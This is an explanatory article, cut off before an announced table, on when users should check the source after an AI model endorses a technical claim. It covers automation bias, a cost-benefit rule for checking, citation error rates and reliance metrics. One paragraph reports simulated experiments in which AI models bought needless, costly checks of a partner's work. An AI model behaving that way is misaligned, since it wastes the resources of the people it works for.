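# How well people judge when to check the source after an AI model endorses a technical claim

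## What does a user decide when an AI model says a claim is right?

When an AI model says a technical claim is correct, the user can accept the answer or check the evidence. The claim might be a line in an audit report, a statement about what a program does, or a figure in a research paper. How well people make this choice is a question in human–computer interaction that predates language models. Researchers earlier studied it in pilots, ship crews and plant operators who worked with automated aids. People can rely on a machine too much or too little, and *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

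In an invented example, a manager is deciding whether to approve a supplier. The manager reads in the supplier's security audit that the auditors tested all 212 access controls (mechanisms that govern who can get into which systems) without exception. The manager gives the report to an AI model and asks whether the report supports that sentence. The model says it does. But a table in the appendix, which the manager has not seen, lists nine of the controls as untested.

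The model's answer is an endorsement, which means a statement that a claim is correct or that its source supports it. The underlying material is the document, data, code, test result or proof that the claim rests on. Here, it is the table in the appendix. Checking means opening the underlying material and comparing the claim with it. The checking decision is whether to accept the endorsement of a single claim or check it.

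Typing "are you sure?" into the chat is not checking in this sense. As Biswas and Lin (2026) point out in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a request for confirmation can send the user back to the same system that produced the claim. In the real chatbot conversations they studied, users often seemed to have nothing else to turn to. Among answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and drew a reply to it, 31.9% invoked research, experts, reports or some other outside authority, while 1.33% contained a web address. Some of that gap may exist because saved chats do not always preserve the links that users saw. The manager is better placed than most of these users because the manager already has the report.

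### Doubt, checking and reliance

Doubt, checking and reliance can all occur between the endorsement and the manager's signature, but researchers often record only reliance. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate the three in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people handle false information from chatbots and similar tools. Doubt, which they call skepticism, is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Their definition of checking, which they call verification, is a little broader than the one above because it includes comparing the answer with any other source. They add that checking may fail to find the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the user decides.

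Suppose the manager approves the supplier. The manager may not have considered the possibility of a mistake. Or they may have considered it but not checked, because the report ran to 140 pages and the approval was due that afternoon. Or they may have read the report's chapter on access controls, found nothing wrong and stopped before reaching the appendix. The approval looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. In the first case the manager needed a reason to doubt, in the second a quicker way to find the evidence, and in the third someone to point to the right page. A refusal is just as hard to interpret. The manager may have found the nine controls, or may have refused without reading the report because they distrust AI models in general. A manager who refused out of general distrust would have reached the right result here, but would also have rejected the supplier if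 the report had been clean.

Most studies record only the final decision, which is not enough to tell these people apart. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies by which of the three steps each one examines. All 18 examine reliance, six examine verification, two examine skepticism, and none examines all three. The count of six may be too high, because the outcomes listed for one of those studies are self-reported reliance and the accuracy of people's answers, neither of which shows who looked anything up. More typically, researchers change something that ought to raise doubt or make checking easier, such as a warning or a displayed source, and then measure whether fewer people follow wrong answers. If fewer do, the researchers infer that people doubted or checked more, but they seldom observe this directly.

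Researchers can observe what a user decides. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded whether participants accepted a model's response as their final answer and, separately, whether they followed the model's links or ran their own internet searches. Liu and colleagues (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a model's responses and followed 77 people as they solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. One habit that distinguished the people who over-relied most on the model was accepting misinformation despite hesitating over it.

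The 18 studies come mostly from areas such as product search, medical questions and quizzes, and Blanchard and colleagues say that direct studies in real settings remain rare. Their count is therefore better evidence of what researchers usually do than of what managers do with audit reports. They do give one reason to expect little spontaneous doubt, which is that people in cooperative conversation seldom question whether a statement is true unless prompted. The manager is trying to approve a supplier, and that job doesn't include grading the model's answer.

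### What opening the source can settle

Checking a claim against its source shows whether the two match, but does not test whether the source is accurate. In the example, the claim misreports its source, and anyone who reaches the table will see that. If the table instead marked all 212 controls as tested, even though the auditors had skipped nine, the claim, the endorsement and the appendix would all agree, and a manager who read every page would find nothing wrong. Only the testers' own records or a new test could reveal the skipped controls.

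Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, measured something close to this distinction on a large scale. They put 11,200 real questions from expert question-and-answer sites to ten AI models with web search, fetched the cited pages where they could, and used another language model, whose gradings they compared with those of human annotators, to grade 761,495 citations. In 30.6% of them the model's sentence distorted the page it cited. In 27.1% the page was of an unsuitable type for the subject, such as a personal blog in answer to a medical question. (An unsuitable page can still be right, so the second figure is only a rough stand-in for bad sources.)

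Choosing an unsuitable page and distorting what a page says were largely unrelated failures. Seo and colleagues also counted a third, in which the page's purpose doesn't suit the question, as when a model cites a promotional page for a matter of fact. If the three were unrelated, about 0.42% of citations should have failed in all three ways, and 0.42% did. There was even a trade-off across models. GPT-5 rarely chose unsuitable pages (8.0%) but often distorted the ones it chose (42.3%), while Claude Haiku distorted far fewer (12.3%) but chose unsuitable ones more often (30.1%). The exact rates will change as new models replace these, but if the failures are independent, a user who confirms that a page supports a sentence has learned very little about whether the page was a suitable source.

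It is not hard to construct a false claim that passes a check against its source. For *DREAM* (2026), a project on evaluating AI-written research reports, researchers built 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false. They gave each false claim a misleading web page that supported it, so a reader who opened the page would have found the claim there.

In March 2026, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* described an anonymous whistleblower's accusations against Delve, a startup that automates compliance work. The whistleblower alleged that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two common information security standards, and steered customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the audit reports. Delve disputes this and, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, attributes the similarity between its reports to standard industry templates. If the allegations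 are true, a customer could have checked a summary against every table behind it without discovering that the evidence was fabricated.

### Names for the errors

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses "over-reliance" for accepting AI output that is wrong and "under-reliance" for rejecting AI output that is right. The manager who signs because of the endorsement over-relies. If the auditors had tested all 212 controls, a manager who dismissed the endorsement and demanded a new audit would have under-relied. In that same case, a manager who opened the appendix, found everything in order and then signed would have done neither. Whether the time spent checking was wasted would depend on what the manager knew beforehand.

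In research on automation, complacency is a form of over-reliance in which people check an automated aid less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A manager is complacent if, after forty good answers in a row from an AI model, they stop opening supplier reports altogether, even for suppliers that will hold customer data. Skipping one report does not prove complacency, because skipping a check can be sensible when the aid is reliable and little depends on the answer.

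Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. A manager shows it by closing the report halfway through because the model has already answered. A manager can also show it after checking the source, by seeing nine untested controls in the report's table and deciding that the table must be out of date because the model said the report was fine.

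### Why trust is a poor guide to reliance

Trust alone may not explain whether a user checks a model's answer. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and they distinguish it from reliance, which is a behaviour. On their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, and trust shapes what people intend to do, but workload, time, effort and self-confidence can affect whether people act on those intentions. In their example, an operator trusts an automated system and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on.

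When an AI model endorses a claim, the same pressures probably favor accepting it instead. Accepting the claim takes no effort and checking it does, so a manager who distrusts the model but has a deadline may well accept it.

Trust in an AI system appears to be loosely connected to following its advice. In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire were more likely to follow the system's recommendations, but the correlation was moderate (r = .425), with trust scores accounting for about 18% of the variation in how far people followed the advice. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to trust the system a little less. Distrust may lead people to the evidence, and the evidence may also give them reasons for distrust, but a correlation cannot show which came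 first. At least one participant described checking because of distrust: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

People can rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students were sceptical of AI systems, citing hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They trusted human experts more but relied more on the AI systems. The researchers argue that competence drives trust, while social factors, which favoured the AI systems, drive reliance. This is qualitative evidence from one group of students, so it shows that trust and reliance can diverge but not how often they do.

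Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a broad impression of a system, whereas reliance happens case by case. The manager might rate the model eight out of ten for trustworthiness. That rating is the same for every sentence in the report, including the one about the 212 controls, so the manager cannot use it to pick out the wrong one.

### Why the question is which claims to check

Users can't practically check every source an AI model cites. The ten models that Seo and colleagues studied produced 1,271,046 citations in 112,000 answers, or about eleven per answer. At two minutes a page, a reader would need more than twenty minutes to check each answer, and would still know little about whether the pages were right. A manager who was going to read every appendix anyway would have had little reason to ask the model. Lee and See observe that trust takes the place of supervision where direct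 observation is impractical.

Participants in the qualitative study *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they chose what to verify based on the stakes, the perceived risk of being wrong, past experience and their own knowledge of the subject. One person verified again "if it really has to be correct", for instance for a university essay. Another 11% said they did not verify at all. These are self-reports and may be flattering, but the factors participants named are sensible and close to those they would consider if they weighed the effort of checking against its benefits.

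The researchers found that when participants did not verify a claim, the usual reason seemed to be that they lacked expertise in the subject. If so, the people least able to spot an error unaided are also among the least likely to look for one. A manager who has never read a security audit may not know that exceptions tend to appear in appendices, or that nine untested controls could matter. The manager may then see little reason to check the sentence about the 212 controls rather than any of the hundreds of others that the model would endorse just as readily.

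## When is checking worth the effort?

The manager in the supplier example could check any of several hundred sentences, and needs some way to tell which ones deserve the time. Decision theory offers a simple test. Let p be the chance that an endorsed claim is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L the loss from acting on the wrong claim, and c the cost of the check. Checking prevents the loss only if the claim is wrong and the check finds the error, so on average a check saves p × d × L. If checks raise no false alarms, the manager should check when

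p × d × L > c

Suppose acting on the sentence about the 212 controls would cost the manager's company 5,000 on average if the sentence is wrong, reading the report properly costs 200 in working time, and that reading finds the error 80% of the time. If p is the probability that the sentence is wrong, checking saves an average of 4,000 × p, which exceeds the 200 cost when p is above 5%.

If a colleague told the manager which page to open, reducing the cost of checking to 10, the threshold would drop to 0.25%. A higher L would also lower it. But if the check can't find the error, for example because the appendix itself is wrong, d is zero and checking isn't worth it however much is at stake.

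Few people could put exact numbers on all four quantities. The rule is still useful as a standard, because without one we can't tell whether someone who skipped a check made a mistake.

The rule assumes that the manager would approve the supplier if they did not check. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption for AI agents deciding whether to re-check stored information. In one example, an agent remembers a shipping address that is sixty days old. If the parcel holds routine documents, re-checking the address takes more effort than the risk of a mistake justifies, so the agent should send it. If the parcel is valuable, the agent should confirm the address first. If the stakes are high enough and the check is imperfect, the agent should decline without checking, because even a confirmation would leave too much risk.

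The manager could end up in the same position. If p is 12% and a check that finds 80% of errors comes back clean, there is still a 2.6% chance that the claim is wrong. If the loss were 1,000,000 and turning the supplier away cost 10,000, approving after a clean check would have an expected loss of about 26,000. The manager should then refuse or look for a better check, since even a clean result from this one wouldn't justify approval.

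### What false alarms add

A check can also turn up an error that isn't there. The manager might misread a table that lists nine controls as outside the audit's scope. If a check does this to a right claim with probability f, and each false alarm costs F, the condition becomes

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F

With f at 5% and F at 1,000, the manager's threshold rises from 5% to about 6.2%. F is small if the manager responds to an alarm by checking the table again, and large if the manager calls off the deal.

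When few claims are wrong, most flags can be false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests AI tools that look for fabricated references. If 2% of references are fake, which the paper treats as a realistic rate, only about one in six of the references flagged by the best independent tool is fake. A user who rejected every flagged reference would throw out about five real ones for each fake.

Failing to find support for a claim is an especially weak sign that something is wrong with it. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, built a program that traces the numbers in AI-written research papers to the files behind them. Human annotators judged 57% of the numbers the program could not trace to be traceable in one sample, and 72% in another.

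### What an endorsement does to p

Before asking the model, the manager has some idea of how often claims like this one are wrong. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the endorsement should change that estimate. Suppose 30% of such claims are wrong, and the model endorses 95% of right claims and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it endorses 665 of the 700 right ones and 90 of the 300 wrong ones. So 90 of its 755 endorsements, or about 12%, are wrong. A check would save 477 on average and cost 200, so the manager should check.

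If the model passes only 5% of wrong claims, it endorses 15 wrong claims and the same 665 right ones, so about 2% of its endorsements are wrong. Checking would now save 88 but still cost 200, so it is rational to accept the endorsement unchecked. A manager who does this will occasionally approve a bad supplier, but that alone would not show the policy was a mistake.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and asked whether each decision supported a short description of it, like those lawyers attach to citations. The models accepted 97.8% of the correct descriptions, 4.3% of those that the decision contradicted, and 15.4% of those that added something the decision did not contain.

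Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested two commercial checkers on 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Each kept about 89% of supported claims and passed about a third of unsupported ones. (Hobbs and Hinson sell a product that combines these checkers with a third model, so they have an interest in showing that the checkers do worse alone.)

The table puts these rates, and the two invented models above, through the same calculation.

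| Model or checker | Right claims passed | Wrong claims passed | Endorsements that are wrong, if 30% of claims are | Endorsements that are wrong, if 10% of claims are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, lenient | 95% | 30% | 11.9% | 3.4% |
| Invented, strict | 95% | 5% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Demir and Canbaz, contradicted claims | 97.8% | 4.3% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Demir and Canbaz, claims absent from the source | 97.8% | 15.4% | 6.3% | 1.7% |
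| Hobbs and Hinson, a commercial checker | 89.1% | 33.4% | 13.8% | 4.0% |

The seven legal models' average miss rate is above the manager's 5% threshold for some kinds of error and below it for others. The claim about the 212 controls contradicts its source, which is the kind of error these models catch best, but only a model that processes the appendix could catch it. Miss rates also vary widely between models. Llama 3.3 70B passed 48.8% of the claims absent from the source, while Gemini 3 Flash passed 3.7%.

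Whether checking is worth the effort depends as much on how often claims are wrong to begin with as on which model endorses them. If only 10% of claims are wrong, the manager should accept endorsements from every system in the table without checking, including the commercial checker that misses a third of errors.

Demir and Canbaz created the wrong claims by having a model distort correct ones, and such errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. The calculation also assumes the pass rates are fixed, which may not be true when one AI model checks the work of another that tends to make the same mistakes.

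### Recent error rates for AI answers with sources

Often the AI model makes the claim itself and links to a source. Its answer then counts as the endorsement, and the share of such claims that their sources fail to support can be used directly as an estimate of p.

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected the AI-written summaries that Google places above its results. They split the summaries into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the cited pages. About one claim in nine (11.0%) lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. The researchers did not fetch pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the share of unsupported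 claims would fall to about 5.3%.

By the manager's figures, checking is clearly worthwhile at 11% and only just worthwhile at 5.3%. Someone who wants to know which film won an award has much less at stake. If a wrong answer is five times as bad for them as having to open the page, they should accept the summary at either rate.

Estimates for health questions differ widely. Xu and colleagues found that 5.2% of health claims lacked support. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that cited them, leaving about 43% unsupported. Their questions were mostly long descriptions of medical problems, whereas Xu and colleagues used trending questions. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues also seem to have applied a stricter test, comparing each statement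 with the pages attached to it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the summary cited. The gap is too wide to apply a figure from one kind of question to another.

Studies of "deep research" tools, which run many searches and write a long report, disagree too. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. The links from leading models nearly always worked, but the linked pages supported 39% to 77% of the claims. The test may be too harsh, because it counted uncertain cases as failures and assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%.

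More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. On this evidence, a longer search should raise the user's estimate of p, even though it may look more thorough.

Newer models are not reliably more accurate, even at the simpler task of summarising a document they are given. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara, on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had an error rate of 5.6%.

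All these figures estimate the chance that a source fails to support a claim, not the chance that the claim is false. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health summaries against criteria written by physicians and found no relation between how accurate a summary was and how well its sources supported it. For a lawyer who will cite the page in court, an unsupported claim is a problem even if it is true. Someone who only needs the claim to be true would need p to be the chance that it is false.

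### Why the best amount of checking is neither none nor all

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki applied similar reasoning to people who monitor automated systems. In *Attention and complacency* (2000), they argued that a missed fault does not prove that an operator was complacent. Operators with many instruments cannot watch them all at once, so even those who check each one as often as its reliability and importance warrant will miss some faults.

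Even in an important task, some claims aren't worth checking. If a wrong claim would cost 100,000 but only one such claim in a thousand is wrong, a check that finds 80% of errors saves 80 on average. Spending 200 on that check makes little sense, especially if the manager could spend the same time on a claim that is more likely to be wrong.

AI models often check too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) put seven models through simulated collaborations in which they could pay to test a partner's work. In 32 scenarios the best choice was to buy no test, but six of the seven models often bought one anyway. In one case the test cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by 0.046. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 could not have reduced later losses even if they had been free, because the information they gave about the partner did not change what the model should do next.

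Users need to check even a reliable aid sometimes to find out how reliable it is. A manager who never opens a report may not notice that an update to the model has raised the share of wrong endorsements from 2% to 12%. Suppose the manager checks ten randomly chosen endorsed claims a year, at a total cost of 2,000. If 2% of endorsements are wrong, there is a 16% chance of finding at least one error. If 12% are wrong, the chance is 63%. One error would not prove that the model had got worse, but it would be a good reason to check more for a while.

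### Combining a cheap check with a costly one

The manager can read the whole report only when a quick check leaves the model's answer in doubt. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out when a quick, unreliable check is enough. In their setup, the quick check gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and a thorough check always gives the correct verdict. They assume at first that the scores are calibrated, so that 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 are right, for example. The best policy then has two cut-offs. The user accepts answers above the upper one, rejects answers below the lower one, and uses the thorough check for those in between.

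Suppose that wrongly rejecting a claim costs the manager 2,000. At a score of w, accepting has an expected cost of (1 − w) × 5,000, rejecting has an expected cost of w × 2,000, and the costly check costs 200. Accepting is cheapest when w is above 0.96, and rejecting is cheapest when w is below 0.10. (The upper cut-off corresponds to a p of 4%, not 5%, because this costly check finds every error.)

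Even perfectly calibrated scores save work only if many of them are close to 0 or 1, a property that Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness. If 88% of claims are right and a tool gives every claim a score of 0.88, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but the manager would still have to check every claim.

They also drop the assumption of calibration and give a procedure that adjusts the cut-offs over time. It also sends a small random share of the high- and low-scoring answers to the more demanding check, for much the same reason that the manager should sometimes check a reliable model. In tests on mathematics problems and puzzles, the procedure was about as reliable as checking everything and needed significantly fewer of the demanding checks.

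Some quick checks are nearly worthless, though. The obvious quick check on a number is to search for it in the source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers in their sample were in the AI system's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A search for the number alone passed 87% to 95% of these. If p is 12%, every error is of this kind, and the search misses 90% of them, then finding the number lowers p only to about 11%. The manager could search the audit report for "212", find it on several pages, and learn almost nothing about whether the auditors tested all the controls.

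### When advice changes what people look up

An endorsement can also affect what the user reads afterward. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) show in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that this effect can make decisions worse even when the advice is accurate and the user is perfectly rational.

In one example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 if the patient is severely ill (a 10% chance), 1 if the patient has a low-risk condition (30%), and −3 if the patient has a condition that makes treatment harmful (60%). Doing nothing is worth 0. Without advice, the doctor finds it worthwhile to pay for diagnostic tests, and the resulting decisions are worth 0.364 on average.

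Now suppose an AI system always correctly tells the doctor whether the patient is severely ill. If the answer is yes, the doctor treats. If the answer is no, treatment is twice as likely to harm as to help, and further tests no longer seem worth their cost. The doctor therefore leaves all the low-risk patients untreated, including those whom tests would have identified for treatment. The decisions are now worth 0.300, which is 17.6% less. The doctor is still better off after counting the savings on tests, but the patients do worse on average.

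Chen and colleagues prove that a model's answer cannot make a rational manager's decisions worse on average when only two states of the world matter, such as whether one sentence is right or wrong. But approving a supplier usually depends on more than one sentence. If the model correctly confirms the sentence about access controls, the manager may close the report before reaching a problem with backups.

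Chen and colleagues also show that whenever advice can be harmful, there is a way of making it steadily more informative that first worsens decisions and then improves them. Their model assumes that users know exactly how reliable the advice is. Real users who overestimate its reliability can make worse decisions even when only two states matter.

### Claims that are cheap or costly to check

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the help of the AI model Claude Fable. The conjecture holds that a map built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant is a non-zero constant. Finding a counterexample was very hard, but it is easy to check one by computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. *Formal Verification of an Explicit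 Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof dated the day of the announcement, and *Jacobian conjecture solution* offers Mathematica code that readers can run.

For a claim like this, c is tiny and d is close to 1, so almost any doubt justifies a check. Asking a model was less reliable. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) recounts that a blogger asked Claude about the counterexample a couple of days after the announcement, and Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem was still open.

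Broad conclusions drawn from many documents are much harder to check. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) looked for conclusions in AI-written reports that were stronger than the cited documents, taken together, warranted. One cited page may support such a conclusion, so a reader who opens only that page will find nothing wrong. The researchers used language models to collect evidence for and against each conclusion from every document the report cited, and then to rate the overstatement from 1 to 5. For every system on every question set (seven systems and four sets), at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers regard as materially misleading.

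Even one of the systems with the least source material drew on about ten documents per report, totalling 40,000 to 55,000 words. Reading that much takes around three hours at 250 words a minute. If those three hours cost 600, a careful reader catches half of the overstatements, and 5,000 is at stake, checking is worthwhile only when p, the probability that the claim is overstated, is above 24%.

The effort a check takes can also depend on whether the claim is true. One contradictory row in a table is enough to refute the claim that the auditors tested all 212 controls without exception, but the manager can confirm it only by going through the results for every control.

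## How do researchers measure whether someone checks well?

To judge how well the manager checks, a researcher would want to know whether each sentence was right, which pages the manager opened, whether those pages could have shown if the sentence was right, what the manager concluded from them, and what the manager did next. Some experiments in a simulated control room, run well before chatbots, recorded nearly all of this.

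### Experiments in a simulated control room

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology had engineering students run the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, an alarm came on and an automated aid named the fault. The student could order the repair at once, or first check the diagnosis against the system's readings, such as tank levels and gas flows. The software hid each reading until the student clicked it, then showed it for ten seconds. The students also had to log carbon dioxide levels every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared, so checking took time away from other work.

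In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey worked out in advance which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis from an automated aid, and measured what share of them a student opened before ordering the repair. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), the experiment was the first to use this method. All 24 students had heard that the aid could fail, but only some had seen it give a wrong diagnosis in training. Those who had seen one checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, 21% of the students followed it, and they had generally not checked enough of the readings.

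In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey changed the kind of failure. During training, about half of their 23 students saw the aid miss two faults without raising an alarm. This made them more watchful for missed alarms. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of them overlooked it, compared with 80% of the other students. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully, as both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings. At the end, 74% of all students followed a wrong diagnosis. Over the first nine faults, these students had opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who caught the wrong diagnosis.

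The students seem to have learned to distrust only the function that had failed, not the whole aid. Someone who has caught an AI model inventing a reference may likewise keep trusting its arithmetic.

So far, wrong actions appeared to come mainly from incomplete checking. Manzey and colleagues complicated this in 2012. In their first experiment, 42 students received 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. They were diligent, opening 93.5% of the necessary readings on average while the aid was right, yet 18 of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. (The aid was still worth having. Even with the wrong diagnosis included, students who used it got about 98% of the faults right, against about 91% for those who worked alone.)

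Eleven of the 18 students had opened every reading they needed. They followed the diagnosis even though the readings contradicted it. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it had spent no longer than on other faults. Manzey and colleagues suspected that some students had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

The researchers tested this with another 88 students. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had looked at and what it had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened everything they needed. Four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of those four said a nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. Only one knew the readings contradicted the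 diagnosis and accepted it anyway.

Half of the 88 students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. In the two-hour sessions, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. The early failure also lowered students' trust in the aid. Their trust slowly recovered as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but they kept up the extra checking. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that this might not last for months in a real job.

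The method is strict because it counts every necessary reading a student leaves unopened as a lapse, even where the checking rule (p × d × L > c) would favour skipping it. However, the researchers had told these students to check every diagnosis. Each student saw only one or two wrong diagnoses, which is too few to show whether any given student checked wrong diagnoses more often than right ones.

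### Recording what people open and look at

The easiest way to measure checking is to ask people how often they do it. Interviews and questionnaires can cover months of ordinary use and can bring out people's reasons. But people forget, and some want to appear careful. In the Berlin experiment with 88 students, 77 caught the wrong diagnosis, and all but four of them could recall every necessary reading they had checked. Four of the five students who had opened everything and still accepted the diagnosis could not. Self-reports may therefore be least accurate for the people whose checking fails, though five people is a very small sample.

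Clicks are better evidence if researchers count clicks on necessary readings separately from clicks on useful extras. In the first of the 2012 experiments, students opened fewer of the extras as the session went on but kept opening the necessary readings at the same rate. A simple count of clicks would have made them look increasingly complacent.

A click on a document is less informative than a click on a gauge. A manager can open a 140-page audit report and read only the summary, so a researcher needs to know which page the manager reached and which page held the answer. Hovering over a link is even weaker evidence of checking, because a cursor can rest there by accident. But if hovering brings up the relevant passage, it may be all the checking that a short claim needs. If the passage already appears next to the answer, a careful reader can check the claim without touching the mouse.

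Browser logs record what people open outside the chat window, such as the cited page, a search engine or another site. Researchers can collect them while people do their own work, without asking anyone to check anything. The logs do not include reading a printed report or asking a colleague, and researchers cannot tell from them whether someone opened a cited page to check a claim or just to learn more. A bigger problem is that nobody planted the errors, so researchers do not know which claims were wrong unless they check them all afterwards. Until they do, they can use the logs to measure how much people check, but not whether they check the right claims.

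Eye trackers record where on the screen a person is looking, so they could distinguish a manager who only opened the appendix from one who looked at the nine untested controls. But people can look at something without noticing what it shows. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at the indicator for their flight management system's mode and still made an error about the mode. It helps to ask people, as soon as they have decided, what the source showed, as in the Berlin experiment.

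### Recording what people decide

Most experiments on AI advice record whether users accept or reject the AI's outputs. The acceptance rate is the share of outputs that users accept as correct. On its own, it is a poor measure of how well they tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 outputs are right. One user accepts those 90 and rejects the 10 wrong ones. Another accepts all 10 wrong ones and 80 of the right ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%.

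The error detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that users mark as wrong. These two users score 100% and 0%. But someone who rejects everything also scores 100%, so the rate means little without the share of right outputs that the same person rejects. The rate also doesn't show how people found the errors. A participant who already knew the answer gets the same credit as one who guessed or read the source. A few experiments come closer to measuring the decision to check by letting people choose between using a prediction and doing more research.

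Researchers have paid more attention to missed errors than to needless rejection. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance. The most common measure, used in 16 experiments, was the accuracy of people's final decisions, which does not distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance.

A person can also agree with an AI model without relying on it. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, if someone's own first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the advice made a difference. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that leave out such cases. Participants answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards, and the researchers count only cases in which the first answer or the advice was right, but not both.

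Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers that the user corrects after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers that the user keeps despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them. On those 80, the user's first answer is right 50 times and wrong 30 times, and the user corrects 24 of the 30. RAIR is 24/30, or 80%. On the other 20 questions, the user's first answer is right 10 times, and the user keeps four of those answers. RSR is 4/10, or 40%. If the user never changes an answer that agrees with the AI, they finish with 78 right answers, two fewer than if they had always followed the AI.

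A design change can improve one measure and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found higher RAIR when explanations included examples than when they only described features of the case, but lower RSR with examples than with no explanation. Both estimates have wide margins of error. Most likely, examples made people more likely to follow the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and reporting only RAIR would have made this look like an improvement.

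The user with 78 right answers also shows why over-reliance rates from different studies are hard to compare. This user ended up agreeing with 16 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, or 80%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* counts only the cases in which a user gave up a right first answer, which this user did six times. That is 60% of the 10 cases in which the user could have made this mistake, but 15% of the 40 cases in which the user and the AI initially disagreed, which is the denominator that Raees and Papangelis give.

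RAIR and RSR suit people who have an opinion before they ask. The manager has no opinion, which is why they asked the model. The two measures also track changes of mind, which need not involve any checking. A participant who switches to the right answer may have read the source or deferred to the AI.

### Checking discrimination

Showing whether someone checks the right claims requires another measure, checking discrimination, which is how much more often a user checks wrong claims than right ones. The table shows three invented users who each receive 100 endorsed claims, 20 of them wrong. The last two columns use the manager's costs, so each wrong claim a user checks saves 4,000 on average, and each check costs 200. The final column assumes that 20 claims in 1,000 are wrong and that each user still checks the same shares of wrong and right claims.

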